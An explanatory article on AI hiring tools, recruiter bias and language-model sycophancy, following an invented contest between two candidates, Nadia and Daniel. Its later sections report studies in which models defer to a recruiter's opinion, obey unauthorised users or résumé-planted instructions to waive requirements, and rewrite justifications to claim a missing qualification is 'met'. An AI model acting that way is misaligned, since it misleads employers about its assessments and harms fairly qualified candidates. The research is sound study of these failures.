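# Using AI to evaluate job candidates: fairness, bias and deference to the recruiter

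## How is AI used to assess job candidates, and where do recruiters' preferences enter?

AI-assisted hiring uses machine-learning software to find, compare, score or summarise job candidates. Older systems rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Newer ones use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes a résumé and written instructions and produces a prose assessment. A recruiter usually writes the instructions and reads the assessment.

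A recruiter who asks a model to assess candidates may already prefer one of them, sometimes for unexamined reasons that have little to do with the work. If the model shifts its assessment to match that preference, its analysis repeats the recruiter's opinion, and colleagues may mistake it for an independent judgement. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the general tendency to agree with or please the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Few experiments have tested it with recruiters, so much of the evidence comes from related questions, such as how models respond to other users' opinions and how people choose between applicants without software.

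Nobody seems to have a firm figure for how many employers use these tools. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), says that 90% of US employers use AI screening and that most of them rely on the same few vendors, but it gives neither a source nor a method for the 90% figure. The data behind the article are more solid. They cover 4 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers in 11 sectors, all assessed by a single vendor's software. The data show that automated screening operates on a very large scale, but not what share of employers use it or how many have moved on to language models. Employers are under clear pressure to automate, as Stanford HAI reports that companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level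 posts as in 2022.

### One application, from search to shortlist

Nadia, an invented applicant, applies for a job as an operations manager at a logistics company. Her application passes through several systems before anyone decides whether to hire her, and these systems work in quite different ways.

The first stage, sourcing, can begin before a candidate applies. A recruiter describes the kind of person the company needs, and software searches professional profiles for people who fit the description. Some systems now do much of a headhunter's work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review centred on 40 representative works, describes a benchmark in which AI agents map the companies in an industry, look up information and find suitable people.

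Next comes matching. The simplest version counts shared keywords, which would hurt Nadia if she wrote "distribution centre" where the advertisement has "warehouse". A neural matching system avoids this by turning each document into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If r is the list for her résumé and j the list for the job, a common measure of fit is the cosine of the angle between them:

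score = (r · j) / (|r| |j|)

The closer the result is to 1, the better the match. To make the lists useful for hiring, developers train the system on past pairs of résumé and vacancy, each with a label such as "the recruiter invited this person to interview". They adjust the system until the pairs that led to an invitation score higher than the rest.

An invitation to interview depends on whether the candidate could do the job, but also on whether the recruiter saw the résumé and what the recruiter liked. Zhao and Wei warn that labels taken from recruiters' behaviour mix up exposure, preference and qualification. A system trained on these labels can therefore reproduce the preferences of earlier recruiters before the current one gives it any input.

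A language model that scores candidates works differently, generating text one fragment at a time based on all the text that came before. To assess Nadia, the employer's software assembles a single input from general instructions, the job advertisement, perhaps a rubric with points for each requirement, her résumé, and anything the recruiter has added. The model then generates a score and some reasons. Her employment record and the recruiter's opinion of her are both text in that input, and only the model's training determines how much weight each receives. If the software requests the score before the explanation, the model generates the explanation with the score already in place, so the reasons may fit the score without having produced it.

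After the interview, a language model may condense a transcript or the interviewer's notes into a page or less, leaving out most of the conversation. Even if every statement in the summary is true, it can favour a candidate by including her good answer about staffing and omitting her weak one about safety, or hurt her by doing the reverse.

A person takes over from the system at the shortlist, at least formally. The vendor that Stanford HAI describes sends the employer a label for each applicant, "recommend" or "do not recommend". Other products return a ranked list or a match score. Zhao and Wei object to treating all these outputs as the same kind of number. They use *qualification* only for evidence that a candidate meets job-related criteria, *preference* for either side's willingness, and *selection* for any filtering that materially affects a person's access to work. A recruiter who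 sees "87% match" beside Nadia's name can't tell how much of that score reflects qualification.

A hiring assistant combines several of these stages, searching for, screening or ranking candidates for the recruiter. Zhao and Wei use the term "recruiting agent" only for a system that tracks where a case stands, uses tools to gather information and adapts its next step to what it finds. Some of these agents can also change records or write to candidates. None of the works they coded shows that such a system can safely make the final employment decision alone.

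An AI recruiting assistant's memory is usually a store of notes kept outside the language model, so the model itself can stay unchanged. The notes record whom the recruiter shortlisted, whom they turned down, and what they wrote about those candidates. When a new vacancy opens, the software looks up the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input along with the new résumés. A developer can also use the same history to retrain the ranking system. The pattern of past decisions is then stored in the system's parameters, where no one can read it as they could read a note.

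### Where a preference can enter

A recruiter cue is anything that indicates to the model what the recruiter wants. In this example, Nadia's vacancy offers six places for one, and her main rival is Daniel.

| Entry point | Example | How it reaches the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement | "High-energy manager for a close-knit team" | The matching system compares every résumé with this wording, and the language model treats it as a requirement |
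| Instructions | "Give extra weight to people from companies like ours" | The model applies the weighting to every candidate |
| Remark about a candidate | "Daniel came across really well" | The remark sits in the input beside the résumés |
| Earlier score | "I gave him 8 out of 10" | The number can pull the model's own score towards it |
| History of choices | The last six people shortlisted all came from two competitors | The assistant retrieves the pattern, or has already learned it |
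| Request to justify a decision | "Write up why we are going with Daniel" | The task fixes the conclusion and the model supplies the reasons |

Many recruiter cues are proper. An employer has to tell the model what the job involves, and a requirement for night-shift experience may be a job-related criterion, meaning one that is relevant to performance and that the employer can defend as such. A preference for experience at "companies like ours" is harder to judge. Such experience could indicate useful knowledge of the trade, but if those companies have mostly employed young men, it could also be a proxy, a feature that looks neutral but tracks a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability.

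Cues such as a job advertisement or an instruction apply to every candidate, so they may disadvantage a group even when nobody has a particular person in mind. A remark or an earlier score concerns only one candidate. An earlier score also creates a risk of anchoring, in which later scores are drawn towards the first, an effect psychologists know well from human judgement.

A recruiter's request to justify a decision already made is an unusual case, because a model that complies may be doing exactly what the recruiter asked. Managers routinely write up their decisions, but the write-up is misleading if someone files it as if it were the assessment that led to the decision.

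A recruiter's preference can also end up looking like evidence. Suppose a warm remark about Daniel leads the model to write a generous summary of his interview, and a second tool then compares candidates using only their summaries. The second tool never receives the remark, so anyone who inspects its input won't see that the remark influenced the summary.

### How preferences work among human recruiters

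This matters mainly because experiments with real employers give good reason to doubt that recruiters' preferences depend only on who can do the job.

The best known of these is a matched-candidate test, which compares applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They drew distinctively White and African-American names from Massachusetts birth records and assigned them to the résumés at random. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that having a White name increased callbacks by about as much as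 eight more years of experience did.

Employers also responded less to better credentials when the résumé had an African-American name. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave half of the résumés more experience, fewer employment gaps and extra skills. The stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American names, an increase that could be due to chance.

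The researchers acknowledge several limits to the experiment. They counted callbacks, not job offers or wages. They varied names, which some employers may not have noticed and which do not represent all African-Americans, and they covered only jobs advertised in newspapers.

Two decades later, a much larger test found a smaller average gap. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, covering up to 125 jobs in different counties for each company. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters suggest that very large employers may be less biased than those in earlier experiments, and that the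 high overall contact rate may also have shrunk the proportional gap.

The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Kline and colleagues also found much smaller racial gaps at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that the way a company organises recruiting affects how much individual preferences influence callbacks. The gaps varied little with the outside firm that ran a company's hiring website, so they think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies. As with the finding about sex, an audit of a hiring assistant that checks only the average could miss bias, because the preferences of two recruiters with opposite leanings could cancel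 out.

Tests of this kind measure what employers do, not whether the person who passed over Lakisha's résumé knew why. Calling a preference unconscious adds the claim that it shapes the recruiter's judgement while the recruiter sincerely gives other reasons. For example, an interview may flow easily because the two people share a background. The interviewer takes the ease for a sign of ability, then writes notes that are entirely about the job. *Finding the Magic Sauce* (Lashkari and Cheng, 2023) describes interviews in which recruiters reflected on cognitive bias. They knew about the problem in general terms, but that is much less than noticing it in a particular case.

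For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite US law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and spent nine months inside one firm's recruiting department. More than half of the evaluators called "fit" the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. By fit they mostly meant similarity in hobbies, background and manner, which they distinguished from the polish a candidate would need in front of clients. About four-fifths used some form of what they called the airplane test, asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate.

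Evaluators had different ideas of fit. Rivera showed them mock résumés, including one for a candidate named Blake, who listed lacrosse, squash and crew. A hiring manager at a law firm that considered itself scrappy rejected him because of those sports, although his grades were good enough and he had some relevant experience. A manager at an old-money investment bank picked him, citing the lacrosse. At the firm Rivera observed, one man did well on the business problem he was given but missed the second round because a manager thought his interest in avant-garde film and eighteenth-century literature made him too intellectual.

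Fit was official policy in these firms, and managers defended it as a way to keep staff in a business with punishing hours and high turnover. An evaluator who disliked the idea applied it anyway. Rivera also notes that interviewers wrote down their impressions more than the details of what a candidate had said, and then argued from those reports in committee. If a company today gives such reports to a language model and asks for a neutral summary, the model will have mostly impressions to summarize. Her evidence comes from an unusual part of the labour market, where nearly everyone who reached an interview had a prestigious degree, and a warehouse or a hospital may hire quite differently. She also could not sit in on the interviews.

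A preference can pass for merit through similarity, or when evaluators adjust the standard to fit the candidate they prefer. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some saw an applicant who was streetwise but had little formal education, and others saw one with the opposite profile. The evaluators treated whichever credentials the man had as the ones a police chief needed, though they did not rate his qualities above those of an identically described woman. In a further experiment, evaluators committed to the criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared.

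These experiments were small, and a later replication of the police-chief study with a far larger sample did not reproduce the main result. Male evaluators favoured the woman overall, and the applicant's sex had no general effect on which criteria people endorsed. Those who favoured the woman included participants who had taken part in similar research before, so some of them may have guessed the purpose and tried not to look sexist. The replication did not repeat the experiment in which criteria were fixed in advance, so only one small hiring study supports that remedy. A 2019 experiment by Ebersole provides some support from outside hiring. People judging research on home care and day care for children tended to find fault with the methods of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, unless they had said beforehand which method they trusted.

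It seems fair to keep the idea as a description of what evaluators can do, without assuming that they reliably do it in favour of men.

### The case of Daniel

At the logistics company, both finalists have now had their interviews. The advertisement asked for five years of managing warehouse shifts, experience with stock-control software and a good safety record. Nadia has seven years, most recently with a team of forty, and has led a switch from one stock-control system to another. Daniel has five years and a team of fifteen, and he already knows the system the company uses. Both have clean safety records. Daniel and the recruiter also discovered that they play in the same amateur football league, and they spent the first ten minutes of his interview talking about it.

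The recruiter writes to the hiring assistant, "I liked Daniel, he seems a better fit. Can you compare him with Nadia for the operations manager role?"

The assistant could put Nadia ahead on experience and team size, mention Daniel's knowledge of the system as a real advantage, and ask what the recruiter meant by fit. It could also use the same two résumés to argue that knowing the system is decisive, that five years of experience is plenty, and that Nadia, who is used to managing a team of forty, might find the job too small. Each point is arguable. If the recruiter had written that Nadia seemed the better fit, the assistant could have written an equally fluent comparison that treated her experience with a larger team as what the job most needed.

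The remark may still contain useful information. Daniel may have given an excellent account of how he handled an accident on a night shift, which the recruiter summed up as "fit", or the recruiter may have been thinking of the football. The assistant can't tell which from the remark alone, and the recruiter might not be sure either.

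## When does following a recruiter's judgement become sycophancy?

An assistant that ignored every remark like the one about Daniel would do its job poorly, because recruiters know things that mostly don't appear in a résumé. They meet candidates, call referees and know which lines of a job advertisement matter in practice. Deference is any movement of the model's assessment towards the recruiter's view, warranted or not. It becomes sycophancy only when the assessment moves further than the recruiter's remark warrants.

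*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief or preference, the response moves towards it, and the response becomes less accurate, gives up independent reasoning or omits a correction the user needed as a result. The test for the last condition is whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. In hiring, that adviser might be an experienced recruiter from another company who doesn't care which candidate gets the job. This adviser's answer would depend on what the recruiter using the AI has contributed.

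### Four kinds of cue

Some cues set a job-related criterion. "The manager has to cover two night shifts a month" is a decision about the work, and the employer is entitled to make it without justifying it to the assistant. The assistant should apply it equally to every candidate, including the one the recruiter likes, and ask about it if the connection with the job is unclear. A criterion can also arrive late. Suppose the recruiter announces after the interviews that experience with the company's own stock-control system is essential, and only Daniel has it. That could be a real need that somebody forgot to put in the advertisement, or the kind of shifting standard that Uhlmann and Cohen looked for in their police-chief experiment. The assistant can apply the new requirement and still point out that the advertisement asked only for experience with stock-control software in general, and that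 Nadia would lead without the change.

Other cues supply new evidence about a candidate. If the recruiter reports that Daniel gave a detailed account of how he cleared a warehouse after a chemical spill, which his résumé omitted, the model should raise its assessment of him on safety. A careful assistant would record this as the recruiter's account and ask whether Nadia got the same question. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) judges a model's revision by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true. That standard seems fair here too, so the higher assessment may be correct even if Daniel's story later proves false.

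A recruiter who says only "Daniel is the stronger candidate" has given the assistant a conclusion without a reason. Recruiters presumably do better than chance, so the opinion is evidence, but weak evidence. The assistant should ask for the recruiter's reasons, change its own assessment only slightly, and report the opinion separately so that colleagues who read the comparison know whose view it is.

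The remaining kind of cue is a preference about a protected characteristic, whether stated openly ("I'd rather have someone younger") or through a proxy. The assistant should leave the preference out of its assessment and tell the recruiter it has done so. Fairness, and in many cases the law, rules out some inferences even when they are statistically sound. For example, a recruiter might have accurate figures showing that older managers at the company leave sooner, but marking down an applicant on that basis would still mean judging one person by the average of an age group.

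### "Culture fit" and "must have played team sports"

"Culture fit" could be any of the four. A recruiter might mean that shift managers at this company write detailed handover notes and that people who skip them cause accidents, which is a job-related criterion with an unhelpful name. The recruiter might have heard Nadia say that she dislikes written procedures, which is evidence. The recruiter might have found Daniel easy to talk to, in which case "fit" is a bare opinion. Or the recruiter might be picturing another man in his twenties because most of the warehouse team are men that age. In Rivera's interviews with elite employers, fit mostly meant similarity, which is a reason not to assume the most innocent reading.

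So the assistant can't classify the phrase and shouldn't guess. It can ask the recruiter what people who fit do at work that others don't. If the recruiter has an answer, both candidates can compete on it. If not, the adviser that Li and colleagues imagine would be unlikely to base a ranking on the word.

"Must have played team sports" is specific and anyone can check it, but it is only an indirect sign of what the recruiter probably wants, which is someone who works well with others. The requirement could also exclude people with some disabilities, or people who spent their free time earning money or looking after relatives, and depending on the sport it may favour men. Nadia has run a team of forty, so the assistant would learn almost nothing more about her ability to work in a team from knowing whether she played hockey at school.

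A good assistant would propose replacing the requirement with what it stands for, such as evidence of leading or working in a team, and explain why. It shouldn't drop the requirement silently, because the recruiter would then misread the ranking. The same requirement might be a good criterion for a youth football coach, so the assistant can't rely on a list of forbidden phrases to decide which requirements to question.

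Evidence is harder to separate from preference when a recruiter who has already settled on Daniel passes on only the favourable parts of his interview. Each part may be true and relevant, but the recruiter's preference has determined which parts the model receives. Asking for the same information about both finalists helps, though it relies on the recruiter remembering Nadia's interview as generously as Daniel's.

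### How far should one remark move an estimate?

For bare opinions and reported evidence, probability theory gives a more exact answer. Suppose that, before any remark, the model puts the chance that Daniel is qualified at 0.5. Suppose also that this recruiter calls 70% of qualified candidates strong, but also 40% of unqualified ones. The recruiter now calls Daniel strong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

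P(qualified | praise) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64

This recruiter praises qualified candidates 1.75 times as often as unqualified ones, so the praise should raise the model's estimate of the probability that the candidate is qualified from 0.5 to about 0.64. A model that moves to 0.9 is about 0.26 too high. An estimate of 0.9 would be justified only if the recruiter praised qualified candidates nine times as often as unqualified ones.

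The answer also depends on what the praise is based on. If the recruiter has read only the same résumé as the model, the starting estimate already includes most of the information in the praise, and the model should not count it again. The praise may still add a little, because the recruiter may have more experience reading résumés. The figures below, like those above, are invented, and all start from 0.5.

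| Basis of the praise | Chance of praise if qualified | Chance of praise if unqualified | Warranted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interview that tested the work | 70% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Mainly the résumé the model has read | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |
| A shared football league | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Bayes' rule also applies to faint praise. If the recruiter in the first row gives a verdict on everyone and does not call Nadia strong, the estimate for her should fall from 0.5 to 0.33. If the recruiter hasn't mentioned her, the estimate should stay at 0.5. A model could easily confuse these two cases.

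Employers rarely know these percentages. They could compare a recruiter's opinions with later performance, but only for the people they hired, which leaves out everyone the recruiter was wrong to reject. The formula is most useful for showing that anyone who defends the move to 0.9 must assume the recruiter is a remarkably good judge.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) based a test of language models on this reasoning. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From those answers they calculated how likely the model should consider the outcome after seeing the evidence, and compared the result with the probability it gave. They ran the test with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named outsider predicting the outcome, then with the user predicting it. The outsider serves as a control.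 If the model's answer shifts under "Sam believes this will happen", only the extra shift under "I believe this will happen" is due to the user being the source. The tasks, none of which involved hiring, were forecasting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

All six models in the main comparison shifted their estimates further towards an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from an outsider. For GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra shift was tiny and would move an estimate of 0.5 to about 0.52. For the smallest model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, it would move the same estimate to about 0.76. GPT-4o mini shifted much more on hearing the outsider's opinion than it did when that opinion was attributed to the user instead, so most of its deference had little to do with whether the opinion was the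 user's.

Atwell and colleagues' method needs care in hiring for two reasons. First, it calculates the correct answer from the separate evidence alone, so it treats any shift away from that answer caused by the user's opinion as an error. This is reasonable when the user has no special knowledge. But a recruiter who spent an hour with Daniel has learned something about him, so the fair control would be a colleague who sat in on the same interview. Second, the method checks a model only against its own starting beliefs. A model that put Nadia at 0.3 because of a bias against women would pass if it then updated correctly on the evidence. Atwell and colleagues also found that when a model had reacted too little to the evidence, the user's opinion often moved it closer to the correct figure, which they describe as being right for the wrong reason.

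Choosing the model that changes its answers least would therefore be a mistake. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, each time adding a confident but false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-4 adopted the false answer in 80% of cases and GPT-5 in 4%. That is a large improvement, but since every claim was false, a model that always ignored other people's claims would have had a perfect score.

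In half of Shapira and colleagues' questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the prompt then suggested the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted suggestions from the user 78% of the time and from a credible source 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 accepted them 21% and 27% of the time. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected many corrections it should have accepted. An assistant that behaves this way might resist a recruiter's "I liked Daniel" but also disregard the news that his safety certificate has expired.

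### Where sycophancy comes from

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. In preference alignment, people or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they pick.

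For several years most researchers blamed sycophancy on preference learning, which trains a model on people's choices between answers. The classic source is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). As Celebi and colleagues summarise it, Sharma's team analysed about 15,000 comparisons between answers and estimated that matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be preferred. Further training on such preferences then amplified the tendency. This account is easy to believe because people like to hear that they are right. It is still the common view among researchers, and 88.7% of the 106 surveyed for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) agreed that preference learning was the main cause.

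Work from late 2026 gives reasons to doubt that preference alignment is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of small open models, using the copies their developers publish from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference alignment. Preference alignment raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one family, the largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came later, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

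The older account could still be right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the fine-tuning examples came from commercial models that had been through preference alignment themselves, so a preference for agreement could have passed from human raters to those models and then to the models fine-tuned on their output. Their results also come from models of three to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

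*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where a model validates a claim when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In three large collections of comparisons, people preferred the more validating answer somewhat more often than the less validating one, with gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate. But when users made mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited from five countries for another collection slightly favoured the less validating one, which suggests that who does the rating matters a good deal.

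The Meta team also tested automated graders, the models developers use in place of human raters. They instructed a grader to reward a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, trained a small model on its scores, and compared the result with a model trained under the opposite instructions. Across 20 values, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the grader rewarded the value and 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite. The team had picked values that were likely to produce this effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often. But a vendor that wants a "supportive" recruiting assistant might well write similar instructions. Including a profile of the user in the prompt had a larger effect than the graders.

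Some of the disagreement about causes may come from treating two behaviours as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from pre-training to release. A claim placed in the prompt swayed even the models that had only been through pre-training, and it swayed them more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Abandoning an answer because the user objected was rare in those early models but appeared in every later version. A recruiter could prompt the first behaviour by telling the assistant at the start that Daniel seems a better fit, and the second by replying "Are you sure?" after it has ranked Nadia first. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models gave up answers they had held firmly about as often as ones they had held loosely.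 If that carries over to hiring, "I think it should be Daniel" could change the assistant's ranking as easily when it had put Nadia far ahead as when the two were close.

However, Yang and colleagues found that models with only pre-training often gave way to objections. The objections in that study included reasons and citations, whereas the plainest one in the other experiment was only that the user didn't think the answer was right. This difference may explain the conflicting results, though nobody has tested that directly.

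The results of Shapira and colleagues fit the idea that deference starts as something useful. When they told models that only an independent grader, and not the user, would see the answer, the user's false belief influenced the answer just as much. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models defer to win approval. In two small open models, they also set to zero 1,000 internal weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also learned less from experts and reference works. A model that treats a recruiter's remark as information about the candidate will defer to it even if nobody trained it to flatter.

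### One word for several behaviours

These studies all use the word "sycophancy", but they have not always measured the same thing. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the methods and found five: giving the user an invented identity, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading words, pairing an image with a false statement, and having another model judge the answers. Their main objection is that sycophancy means ingratiating oneself with somebody, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the behaviour as ingratiating. They argue that researchers who haven't measured this should use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

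Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on one well-known test, which measures whether a model gives in to factual objections, and as the least sycophantic on another, which measures whether it validates people who ask for personal advice. An employer choosing a hiring assistant by either score would learn little about how it treats candidates. Nearly all the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed widely about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

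Researchers have since begun to ask users about sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures how sycophantic people find a response, and Ye and colleagues report that it distinguishes between uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, which people dislike to different degrees. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) grades how far a response validates the user's side of a conflict.

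However, asking recruiters wouldn't settle the question in hiring. A recruiter who receives a well-argued case for the candidate they already liked is poorly placed to notice a problem, and the other candidate, who loses out, never reads the exchange. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) draws a more useful distinction between substantive sycophancy, where the judgement itself shifts, and social sycophancy, which covers praise, tone and other ways of validating the user.

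In hiring, a model is sycophantic when its assessment of a candidate moves towards the recruiter's view by more than the recruiter's cue warrants. This definition withstands the objection, and it makes no claim about the model's motives or the recruiter's feelings. Somebody still has to decide what the cue warrants, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree. Where an experiment shows only that an assessment moved, "deference" is the accurate word, and using it concedes much of what Batzner and colleagues ask for.

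The definition also has to cover what an assessment leaves out. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated subtle shifts towards a user's position, such as presenting facts selectively, about as sycophantic as open agreement. An assistant does Nadia no harm by warmly thanking the recruiter for a helpful remark if it still ranks her first, but she may lose the job if it omits her team of forty from a coolly worded comparison of the finalists.

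## Do models change their assessments to suit the recruiter?

For a cheap, direct test, researchers could give a model Nadia's and Daniel's résumés a few hundred times, add "I liked Daniel" to half of the requests and compare the rankings. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Researchers have instead tested cues that resemble this remark to varying degrees, such as an order to shortlist someone, the wording of a job advertisement or an old score left in the file. Most of the models responded to these cues, some strongly and others very slightly.

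### An order to waive a requirement

In many companies, some people apply the hiring rules and others can change them. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested whether language models maintain this division. In its simulated screening system, an ordinary recruiter could ask for an assessment or an explanation, but only an administrator could waive a mandatory qualification. The test used 56 invented résumés for 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. Half of the résumés met every requirement, and the other half were copies that lacked three required qualifications.

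In one test, a user with no authority to waive requirements told four open-weight models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) to ignore a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist that person. When the instructions contained only the hiring rule, the models complied with the user about 65% of the time. Compliance fell to about 6% when the instructions added that users could not change the rule. Marking the user's text as separate from the employer's instructions reduced it to about 1%.

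The 65% may overstate the problem. In that condition the model wasn't told that the user lacked authority, and real recruiters sometimes have good reasons to waive a requirement, so going along with the request isn't necessarily sycophantic. The drop to 6% suggests that the models mostly lacked information about who was in charge. With the safeguards, three of the four models still complied every time an authorised administrator asked for an exception, so they weren't simply refusing everything. But if an employer's instructions don't say who is in charge, anyone who can type into the system can, in practice, change its hiring rule.

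### When the reasons change too

The models also had to report which requirements each candidate met and explain why. Roy and colleagues compared 2,191 pairs of reports, each pair about a single résumé. One report was an ordinary assessment, and the model wrote the other under pressure to reach the opposite decision. The pressure came from either an unauthorised user or instructions the candidate had planted in the résumé, and the published counts seem to combine the two. The decision flipped in 93 pairs, and in all 93 the justification had a new problem. Only 8 of the 2,098 pairs in which the decision stayed the same had a new problem in the justification.

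The design made a result of 93 out of 93 almost inevitable, because neither the résumé nor the rule had changed. If the original decision was correct, any justification for the opposite one had to misstate the evidence, contradict the decision or rely on a waiver that nobody present had the authority to grant.

In one published example, the model switched from rejecting a candidate to shortlisting them, changed its finding on the requirements from "not met" to "met", and wrote new reasons to match. In another, it switched from shortlisting to rejecting, but its explanation still supported shortlisting. A careful reader would notice this contradiction, but a report with a false finding of "met" looks like any other favourable assessment. Roy and colleagues do not say how many of the 93 reports had rewritten findings and how many had explanations that contradicted the decision.

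Suppose the operations manager must hold a first-aid certificate, and Daniel doesn't have one. Under pressure, the model might raise his score from 6 to 8 but still list the certificate as missing, so readers can see that the score is too generous. It might write that the recruiter has waived the certificate, so colleagues know whom to ask. But if it writes that Daniel meets the requirement, the interviewer won't ask about it, and Nadia, who has the certificate, loses her advantage. Daniel may end up in charge of a night shift without the training. If Nadia complained, the company's records would support the decision.

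A rewritten justification does more damage than a changed score, because people check a score by reading the reasons for it. If those reasons are false, they can check the score only against the original résumé, which they were using the model to avoid reading. Roy and colleagues recommend that hiring systems keep the evidence, the findings, any waivers and the final decision separate in the record. They add that nobody yet knows whether such records would help human reviewers catch mistakes.

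An employer that checks only whether the decision changed would also miss a few cases. In another of the published examples, the model kept its decision but changed its reasoning. This was rare, with 8 cases in 2,098.

The experiment still doesn't closely match the example of the recruiter's remark about Daniel. GPT-5.6 wrote the résumés, nobody observed a recruiter at work, and the models sometimes overlooked a missing qualification even without pressure from the user. More importantly, the user in the experiment gave an order, whereas the recruiter only expressed an opinion. An order puts more pressure on a model, so it could have a larger effect than a remark, but it is also easier to recognise and forbid. A recruiter who says "I liked Daniel" isn't asking the model to break any rule, so telling the model that users may not change the rules wouldn't stop the remark from influencing its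 assessment.

### Advertisements that ask for polish and fit

A recruiter can also influence an assessment through the job advertisement, without mentioning any candidate. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 pairs of advertisements, each pair sharing a job title such as software engineer or data analyst. One version promised equal opportunity and structured evaluation, and welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style", phrases modelled on what Rivera had heard from interviewers at elite firms.

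Six small open-weight models, with three to eight billion parameters, then acted as recruitment agents. They rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's race. Each average below comes from 120 ratings, one from each model for each of 20 advertisements.

| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive wording | "Fit" wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
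| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

The last column is close to a deference shift, the change in a candidate's score from adding a recruiter cue and changing nothing else. Differential deference is the difference between two groups' shifts. Here it is 1.2 points between Black and White candidates, which is large on a ten-point scale.

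In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's averages, White candidates were rated lowest under the inclusive wording, by more than a point. They were still rated lowest under the "fit" wording, but all four groups were then within about half a point of each other. The "fit" wording therefore removed non-White candidates' lead without putting them behind on average, which is a narrower result than the penalty on non-White candidates that the paper describes. Mistral was the only model that clearly put them behind, rating them 1.27 points below White candidates when the advertisement stressed fit, and an employer using it would not see that gap in the average across models.

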